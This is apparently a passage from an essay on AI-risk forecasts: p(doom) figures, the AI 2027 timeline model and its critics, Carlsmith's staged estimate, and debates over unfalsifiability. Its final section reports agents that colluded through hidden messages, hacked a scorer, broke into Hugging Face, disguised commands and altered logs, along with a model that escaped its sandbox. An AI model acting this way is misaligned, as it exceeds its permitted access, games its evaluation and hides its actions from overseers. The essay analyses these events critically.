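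Stating a probability also takes very little effort. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and each gave a probability, a 90% interval and a brief explanation. The models learned from human writing, very likely including reports of these surveys, so by Goldman's quotient their agreement with the researchers adds almost no evidence.

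### Three ways to justify a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not use such probabilities to guide policy. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

A forecaster could estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a comparison group a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these cases provide no information about whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

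A forecaster could reason from a theory, as astronomers do about asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, and can estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on inventions and political choices, and nobody has comparable equations for those.

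A forecaster could instead cite her record as a reason to trust her. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fails too, because a record is weak evidence of how well someone estimates the risk of rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another at one in a million. The first may have the better overall score because she is good at everyday questions, even if she overestimates every tiny risk ten-thousandfold.

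They think what remains is a guess. They add that stating a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause in AI safety circles. If so, an outsider can learn about the speaker's loyalties from the number, and the same could be true of a scornfully low number in other groups.

### Checking the trillion forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor support the point about records with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F states them exactly, and G does the same but never states a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of small risks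 is "simply empirically undetectable".

The trillion figure depends on F and G forecasting different events. Nearly all of the difference between their scores is then luck, because one of them happened to get more predictable questions. If they forecast the same events, their forecasts are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1%, so those scores cancel exactly.

Only the tail is left. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. By the earlier formula, G's expected penalty on an event with a true probability p below ε is (ε − p)². Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which the penalty is zero, this comes to

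ε³ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

The difference between their scores on a single event has a variance of about ε⁴/3. For F to lead with 95% probability after N events, the expected lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) ÷ (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1 ÷ ε² ≈ 81,000

Only about 800 of these events have a true probability below 1%, and an examiner could leave out the rest. The real requirement is somewhat higher, because only about four of the 800 would happen and the normal approximation is rough with so few. If the two forecasters were given different events, the same method would require about two trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's arithmetic is therefore sound for the case they describe, but anyone who wanted to compare two forecasters would give them the same questions.

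Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chances are one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If the 1% forecasts were accurate, that would happen only 5% of the time. Smaller stated probabilities take more events to test, about 30,000 for someone who says 1 in 10,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. They say an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a very low forecast if the event happens. They say more accurately in a footnote that she should report the average. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the average is about 5%, which is the right probability for someone with those beliefs even though it looks biased towards the high end.

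### Whether skill carries over

Eight hundred long-shot forecasts would have to cover events like bank failures, volcanic eruptions and record temperatures. A forecaster who did well on them would have shown that she can use base rates, but extinction from AI has no base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. We would want to see her evidence, and her record on elections would hardly count. This objection is the stronger half of their argument, and correcting the trillion figure doesn't answer it.

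They do accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further ones. A forecaster could try to extend this inference one step at a time, from what AI systems will be able to do, to how often they will escape their makers' control, to how much damage they will cause. Each step takes her further from questions on which anyone's forecasts have been scored.

People who defend stated probabilities argue that forecasts for the next few years can be proved wrong, and that we should trust a forecaster's picture of the future less if the pace of AI keeps surprising him. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 40% chance of a serious incident before the end of next year and a relaxed one gives 5%. If an incident happens, the outcome favours the worried forecaster by 8 to 1. If none happens, it favours the relaxed one by 95 to 60. We can learn from this whose view of AI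 is working better, but it bears on extinction only if the forecasters also based their p(doom) on that view, rather than guessing.

Grace instead replies that guessing is unavoidable. A government that regulates AI, or decides not to, is already acting on some guess about the danger. For example, a rule that costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster valued at $100 trillion is worth having, on a plain comparison of costs and benefits, if the risk is above 0.02%. An official who rejects the rule is acting as though the risk were below 0.02%, unless she thinks the rule wouldn't work or objects to it on principle.

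The same calculation shows why Narayanan and Kapoor are nervous. If the disaster is the loss of every future generation, the harm can be set as high as anyone likes, and then even a one-in-a-billion risk would justify almost any rule, so the probability would barely matter. They also hold that a government must be able to explain to its citizens why it restricts them, and "some experts guessed 10%" is a poor explanation. That seems right, but it is a reason to ask for the arguments behind a number rather than to hide it, since hiding it would explain even less.

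### Numbers close to zero

The demand for a reference class or a theory applies equally to people who dismiss the risk. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who, according to Field, believes it is "effectively zero". But Field's reference list gives LeCun's figure as below 1%. That could mean one in a billion or 0.9%, and no government would ignore astronomers who reported a 0.9% chance of an asteroid strike.

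Narayanan and Kapoor give no estimate of their own, but they do make judgements about the size of the risk. They say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies that the highest estimate they would call optimistic is roughly 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. In a comment on the essay, one reader asked how they could know this if the uncertainty applies in both directions.

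They answer such objections by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable rule for making laws, but it only determines who has to argue first and has no bearing on how large the risk is.

Justifying a very low probability of catastrophe takes a great deal of knowledge. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure of an argument that, if sound, makes catastrophe impossible, and would put the risk at 5% if the argument is flawed. Her overall estimate should then be 1% of 5%, or 0.05%, which is 500 times one in a million. Very high estimates, such as Yampolskiy's 99%, have the same problem. If he allowed a 10% chance that his case is mistaken, and a 10% risk in that event, his estimate could not exceed 91%.

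These inputs are guesses too, and the calculation can't show that the danger is real, since someone could do a similar one for the alien landing. A sceptic could fairly reply that even if her argument failed, the risk would be far below 5%, but she would have to explain why.

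## Quantitative models in long-range forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't want her number to look like a guess can publish the calculation behind it. The calculation might be a simulation with thousands of runs or just a few percentages multiplied together. Most readers can't check either, and both look to them much like an engineer's calculations for a bridge.

Some quantitative models produce a conclusion, while others only present a judgement the forecaster had already made. An outsider can tell which kind a model is by changing its input data and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If the conclusion stays the same whatever the data, the forecaster's opinion must be entering the model some other way.

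Sensitivity analysis is a more thorough version of this test, in which modellers vary a model's inputs and structure to see which of them drive its output. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), written during the COVID-19 pandemic when governments were relying heavily on models, asks modellers to vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations. It also asks them to avoid needless complexity, disclose the values behind a model's design, avoid false precision and admit ignorance. Andrea Saltelli told UOC (2020), the Open University of Catalonia's news service, that some models grow so big and slow that nobody can study their properties. His co-author Daniel Sarewitz said in Medical Xpress' *Role models* (2020) that the group wanted "full and frank disclosure", not an end to quantification.

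### Forecasts based on the brain

Early models of AI progress compared computers with brains. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used such a comparison to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy produced a much more detailed version, known as the biological anchors report. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then forecast when falling prices, larger budgets and better algorithms would make that training affordable. Her median date was 2050.

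*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that modest changes to the estimate of the brain's efficiency can move the forecast date by decades. Tom Davidson's later model allowed for AI systems speeding up AI research, which added more parameters that are equally uncertain and dominate the result. Other forecasters say that correcting a few of his inputs moves the median from about 2040 to about 2030. His model therefore responds to evidence, but nobody should have treated 2040 as precise.

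### The AI 2027 equation

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Alongside the story, the group published a simulation to show why it took the date seriously. Eli Lifland, one of the simulation's main authors, said in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50) that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. The median estimates were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland.

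The simulation estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineers 30 times faster and more cheaply. It began with measurements by METR, which times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people. The best system in early 2025 had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, and the forecasters thought horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

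The forecasters gave substantial weight to growth that keeps accelerating. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, their account of the method, gives the rule: "each successive doubling takes 10% less time." The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. Write H₀ for the starting horizon, T₀ for the first doubling time and α for the reduction, here 0.1. The time needed for n doublings is then

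t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

Since the horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, solving for n gives the horizon at any time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

As n grows, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into T₀/α, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value H₀, because T₀/α doesn't depend on H₀.

A sensitivity analysis of this one curve is easy to do by hand. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out both the extra time the forecasters allowed for making the AI cheaper and faster and the speedup they expected from AI helping with research.

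| Setting | Months to reach the target |
|---|---|
| 15-minute start, 4.5-month first doubling, 10% reduction, ten-year target | 37 |
| Start at 30 minutes | 36 |
| Start at 15 nanoseconds | 45 |
| Target of a month and a half | 29 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 21 |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 74 |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 51 |
| Doublings never get faster | 73 |

Starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter adds only eight months to the forecast. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the same change would add more than 13 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the doubling time and the 10% reduction per doubling, and hardly at all on the measured horizon. The forecasters varied the doubling time between simulation runs, but kept the 10% fixed and gave little reason for choosing it.

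### What the critics found

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a physicist who blogs as titotal derived this equation from the published code. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had already run the whole simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Its most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035 because many runs used slower curves.

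The forecasters replied that a much shorter starting horizon should come with a much longer first doubling, because they thought doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. This is a fair point about how to use the equation. If we extend the 10% rule backwards, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes 16 years, and the horizon needs about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. But the published code did not link the starting horizon to the first doubling time. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, largely defended the forecast but agreed that the nanosecond result showed something was wrong.

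titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a few months. With different assumptions about the curve and about which points to trust, titotal could put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The forecasters said they liked this part of the critique and agreed with it.

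The clearest case of decoration was in the forecasters' preferred version of the model. It started from the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The write-up reported an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for that date, based on an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores. titotal searched the code and found that it never used the curve. Instead, Lifland had entered his own range of September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic had entered August 2025 to November 2026. Doubling every past score would not have changed the simulation's result unless the forecasters had also changed the ranges they entered.

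titotal at first accused them of hiding this, but withdrew the charge because a table in the write-up did list the ranges. The forecasters said that the curve had informed their judgement and that they had given reasons for departing from it. They also admitted that the RE-Bench step had little point and was partly a result of working against a deadline, and they dropped it from their next model.

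Running the model backwards exposed another fault: it implied that help from AI had made AI progress in 2025 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's estimate was 3% to 30%. Lifland traced the mismatch to a coding mistake, and correcting it moved the median date nine months later. He and his colleagues paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After they addressed both critics' points and made a few improvements of their own, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

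Almost none of that shift came from new evidence about AI. Lifland's personal median of 2030, which allowed for unknown mistakes, was closer to the corrected result than the original simulation was. The group also conceded that a graph it had used to compare new AI systems with its forecast did not come from the simulation. It added that the simulation's central path was lower in 2025 than the graph's curve, so new results would have looked even better against it.

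### What the forecasters still defend

The forecasters still defend accelerating growth, and now think it deserved more than the 45% weight they gave it. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. If AI can reach that point after a finite amount of improvement, growth must eventually be faster than exponential. titotal doubted that an infinite horizon makes sense, since a person given unlimited time could accomplish a great deal.

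Even if the forecasters are right, their argument doesn't establish that the acceleration has already begun at 15 minutes, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied. The estimates suggested that the formula accelerates too early, and that the change becomes substantial only for tasks lasting weeks or months. He could not find a better formula that was as simple, so he kept this one and reduced the 10% to 8%.

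He and Kokotajlo also defend modelling in general. Like Grace, they think guessing is unavoidable, and they prefer a guess informed by a rough model to intuition alone. Other people can also find the errors in an explicit model. A stranger could change one line of the AI 2027 code, get an absurd answer and show why. Nobody can test a date this way when a sceptic or an enthusiast simply announces it. Zvi thinks most claims in the debate would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny.

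The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that warnings about AI need formal modelling and peer review. Zvi answered that such public criticism *is* peer review. The critics did examine the code more closely than the referees of the Bible codes paper could have examined its list of rabbis. But referees read a paper before publication, and titotal looked into this model only after the story had spread, partly through a video with millions of views. The forecasters reply that it was the story that went viral, not the model, and that they had warned readers about their uncertainty. Both points are true, but readers who never opened the model could still see that the story had one, and the graph and code repository made the story look more rigorous.

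### New models and moving dates

The group released a new model in December 2025. It predicts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. With Lifland's settings, it puts the superhuman coder about three to five years later than the old model did. The forecasters attributed two years of the largest difference, five years, to a smaller benefit from AI that helps with research, and one year each to revised settings, slower growth in computing and staff, and the need to run experiments. They said better modelling had changed their views more than new data had.

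AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates the other way, bringing Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 after METR published a revised trend and results for new systems. That is a sound way to update a model on evidence. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

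Nobody is sure what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. The measurements also depend on statistical choices. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's public data and found an alternative model that predicted AI systems' successes better overall than METR's method.

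In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI). The forecasters subtract 1 from the uplift, so that zero means no benefit, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

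Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2 is uncertain. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was probably too low. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation takes 44 months and moves the date from 2028 to 2030. The growth rate draws on surveys of Anthropic employees, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo thought employees probably overestimate the benefit, and used a slower growth rate than the surveys implied.

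All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods, which also share a forecast of computing and research progress. The forecasters tried to choose their settings without looking at the results, though Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his. They acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views.

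Forecasters also adjust the model's results by intuition. The AI Futures Project compared Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts and attributed their biggest disagreement outside the model to "a pure vibes-level difference". Readers can therefore judge how much the model contributes by comparing its output with each forecaster's final date.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Some forecasters break a question into stages instead of using a trend. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He set out six claims about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

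| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and acts with great skill | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some such systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This ends with humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
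| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes in the probabilities can double a product like this. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten points from each gives 1.8%. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a claim was 40% or 50%, so the result is much more uncertain than "5%" suggests.

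The best-known objection to this method is that splitting a claim into stages tends to make the estimated probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any stage a very high probability, and even ten stages at 90% each multiply to 35%. They also forget how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him 50% at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same result.

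The multiplication is still valid, since Carlsmith asked for the right conditional probabilities, but a reader has reason to suspect that the estimates are too low. Someone who wanted a high figure could split up the safe outcome instead. If six things all have to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. A forecaster can check for this effect by estimating the probability of the whole claim before splitting it, then splitting both the disaster and the safe outcome into stages. If the answers disagree widely, the number of stages strongly affects the result.

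Carlsmith's inputs are all judgements, so new evidence changes his result only if it changes his mind. His table is still more useful than the 5% figure alone, because critics can say where they disagree. Someone who would change only the third probability, to 80%, gets about 10%. She and Carlsmith can then argue about how hard it is to build safe systems.

### Models of slow or harmless AI

People who expect AI progress to slow down can also choose an equation that guarantees their answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links time horizons to the growth of computing power through a model in which better algorithms come from running experiments on computers. In this model, if computing power grew half as fast, the seven-month doubling time that METR measured from 2019 to 2025 would become 14 months. A thousandfold increase in the horizon would then take almost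 12 years instead of six.

The forecast changes when its main input changes, and the researchers checked part of the theory against two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But their equation rules out rapid AI self-improvement through better software alone, an assumption they acknowledge is contestable. Citing the paper as evidence against rapid self-improvement would therefore be circular, as would citing the AI 2027 curve as evidence of an infinite time horizon, which follows from the 10% rule.

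Sceptics often expect an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Many technologies have followed one, but it's nearly impossible to work out from early data where such a curve will level off. titotal drew one that levelled off at a time horizon of ten hours, so that superhuman coders never arrived, and said that this limit was arbitrary. The AI 2027 forecasters had the same problem with RE-Bench. They assumed a ceiling about a third above the best human score, which guaranteed that AI would pass that score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the scores AI systems already had, and titotal did not believe that result either.

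A forecaster who thinks AI is harmless can also support her view by multiplying probabilities. If she lists six conditions for a catastrophe and gives each a 50% chance, her estimate of the risk is 1.6%. If she divides the same story into ten conditions and still gives each 50%, her estimate falls to 0.1%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

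## Conditional wording and claims that cannot fail

Forecasters also use conditional wording, writing that AI "may" do something, will do it "if" progress continues, or does it in a "scenario". An engineer inspecting a dam might use such words in different ways. If she thinks the dam has a one-in-five chance of failing this winter, "it may fail" is a vague but honest report of her uncertainty. Saying that it will probably fail if the river rises above six metres limits her forecast to a condition, and a flood that high would test it. But if she says only that the dam may fail some day, no number of winters without a failure would prove her wrong.

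A forecaster can change what a prediction meant after the fact. Suppose an engineer predicts that a dam will fail if the river reaches seven metres, and the river reaches that level but the dam holds. She could admit a mistake, or she could say she had meant a faster rise. Outsiders can't tell from her original sentence which she will do, so they have to look at how much she specified beforehand.

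### Rescues and repairs

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people could "immunize" any theory against criticism. He credited the term to Hans Albert (quoted in Ondráček, 2021). *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (Boudry and Braeckman, 2011) describes two ways believers do this. An immunizing strategy is an argument they bring in from outside a belief system to protect it. For example, an astrologer might answer a failed test by saying that science has been wrong before, which has nothing to do with the stars. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the belief system itself. For example, if part of a conspiracy theory is that the plotters destroy all evidence, a lack of evidence fits the theory.

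Boudry and Braeckman also describe people who switch between a strong and a weak version of a claim. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this after the motte and bailey of a medieval castle, whose defenders prefer to live in the pleasant but exposed bailey and retreat to the motte, a stone tower, when attacked. Under criticism, someone who says "AI will kill everyone" can fall back on "AI could be dangerous", and someone who says "AI is just another tool" can fall back on "AI won't change everything overnight".

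Some revisions are legitimate, however. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a revision progressive if it predicts something new, and he hoped some of those predictions would be confirmed. He called a series of revisions degenerating if they only rescue the theory from known facts. If the astronomers had said only that the planet was invisible, they would have saved Newton's theory without making a new prediction that could fail.

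According to *A contextualist solution to the demarcation problem*, philosophers now mostly think that single tests like Popper's and Lakatos's are too rigid to separate science from everything else. Lakatos's contrast still works for the narrower task of judging how someone responds to a surprise.

### Scoring a forecast with a condition

"If A happens, there is a 70% chance of B" works like a bet that is called off if A doesn't happen. The forecaster gets an ordinary Brier score for her 70% only if A happens. Suppose she publishes 50 such forecasts on unrelated subjects, and each condition has a 4% chance of being met. She can expect about two scores, and there is a 13% chance that she will get none.

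A rare condition also reduces the expected penalty for exaggerating. Someone who believes the probability is 30% but states 70% normally adds (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16 to her expected Brier score. If the condition has a 4% chance of being met, she adds only 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.0064.

She can fix this by also forecasting the condition, and what will happen without it. If she gives A a 20% chance, and B a 60% chance with A and a 10% chance without it, her overall probability for B is

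0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%

Other people can then score her whatever happens, as long as they can tell whether A happened.

That last requirement is a problem for the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Companies may already have broken this condition. Sam Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had paused training after its agents attacked another company in July, though Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that he did not say which models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But OpenAI later warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans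 losing control*. This suggests OpenAI thought development was still going at about full speed.

The forecasters need to say how long a pause must be to break the condition, because if any pause does, nobody can score these forecasts any more. One of Kokotajlo's calculations had an automated coder arriving in 21 months. A two-week pause is about 2% of that time, far too little to excuse a large miss, but a year-long pause by every leading company would be a good excuse. The forecasters might treat an early arrival as a success and blame a late one on the pauses. They could rule this out by promising now to add only the length of any industry-wide pause to their dates.

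The AI Futures Project forecasters have given outsiders other ways to check their forecasts. In the comments on their first update of 2026, they said that a clearly accelerating METR trend would shorten their timelines, and that a solid trend in coding uplift would be better evidence than time horizons. In August they also compared events with *AI 2027* and estimated that progress was 70–90% as fast as in the story. At that pace, an event the story placed 20 months after publication would take 22 to 29 months. The comparison is useful, though the forecasters are assessing their own predictions.

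### The year in the title

Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the forecasters replied in January 2026 that they had never been confident that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work people do) would arrive in 2027. For most of the team, 2027 was the most likely year or close to it, but not the median.

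A forecaster's most likely year can differ from her median. Suppose she gives 2027 a 14% chance, gives every other year less, and reaches 50% only in 2030. Then 2027 is her most likely year and 2030 is her median, but she thinks there is an 86% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. The forecasters' simulation had already given a wide spread of dates, so they didn't invent this defence afterwards. But they chose a title that most readers would take as a date. They will get credit for the title if AI takes off in 2027, and can point to the median if it doesn't.

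Calling the story a "scenario" gives the writers similar protection. A month-by-month story is bound to get some details wrong, so one mistake can't refute it. One correct detail is also weak evidence for the story unless the writers said beforehand which details mattered. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update with a title that is much easier to prove wrong, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It gives a specific year, and its only hedge is "looks like".

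### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

People who expect extinction but give no date are open to a more serious charge, that their claim cannot be falsified. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three critics have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose opponents say its work will destroy the world.

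The book argues that training will leave AI systems with preferences that nobody chose, much as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream. It claims that once such a system is more powerful than people, it will kill them as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they say that if the theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

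Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its internal state, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since she might be planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's book has what Boudry and Braeckman call a built-in defence mechanism, because friendly behaviour counts little against its claim. The claim could still be right, since a spy also behaves like a loyal employee. And nobody trained the colleague on millions of examples to act kindly, so her kindness is better evidence of her intentions than a chatbot's friendliness is of its own.

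However, the book's online appendix also lists bad behaviour by real AI systems, such as cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as just what the theory predicts. If bad behaviour counts as evidence for the theory, good behaviour must count as evidence against it. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 50% chance of being right, and thinks such bad behaviour is 80% likely if it is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. Seeing the behaviour raises her estimate to 57%, and not seeing it would have lowered it to 33%. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that good behaviour is only weak evidence against their theory, but they still have to count it.

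Barnett and colleagues call the behaviour on the list "distinctly human, not alien". But human behaviour ranges from baking cookies to mass murder, so a theory of "human drives" doesn't rule out much either. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that an AI's preferences can be dangerous without being alien, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a serious risk.

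Another reply on the forum was that the case for danger is logical rather than empirical, and that the relevant behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That may be true, but the logic starts from premises about what training does to a system, and researchers can test some of those now. Defenders can also point out that many of them expected AI systems to become agents with goals when other people expected passive tools. This was a real prediction, but it can't settle an argument with someone who also expected agents and thinks engineers will keep them under control. Only an event that the two sides forecast differently could settle it.

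### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meant to keep them isolated from one another, and mistakenly gave them some impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

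Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised this was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran.

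Astral Codex Ten called such an event "the world's most predictable thing". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, and in *The Hugging Face Incident* he credits that story with describing the mechanism more than a year earlier: companies would train AI systems on tasks like coding and hacking, which would give the systems goals based on succeeding at tasks. That fits the attack well, but it is a general mechanism, not a dated forecast that agents would break into another company.

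Barnett and colleagues had allowed for this behaviour too. Eight months before the attack, they named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. In reward hacking, an AI system gets a good score in a way its makers did not intend. By July there were many other signs of it. Fortune (2026) reported that METR could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because it tried to cheat so often. In May, OpenAI had said that another model got around its sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to work in, to post test results on a public website.

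The details were much harder to predict. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and was one of the investigators, lists five things she got wrong. She had expected a few agents, not 1,200, and had wrongly thought they wanted to steal the answers. She also had not expected so much illicit messaging, agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the group, or such elaborate attempts to alter the logs. Cotra takes the danger of an AI takeover very seriously, so her surprise suggests that the general theory did not imply these details.

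The attack is evidence against the view that language models only imitate text and so would never pursue a goal by unwelcome means. It helps less in deciding between the views of Yudkowsky and Soares and those of Barnett and colleagues, who had written that harmful behaviour was rare. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were at most 6% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Cotra writes that the agents pressured each other into sacrifices "in a very human way", which fits the theory of human drives but is not reassuring.

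The two sides disagree most about what more powerful systems would do, which METR's investigation did not cover. It left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run the main model involved.

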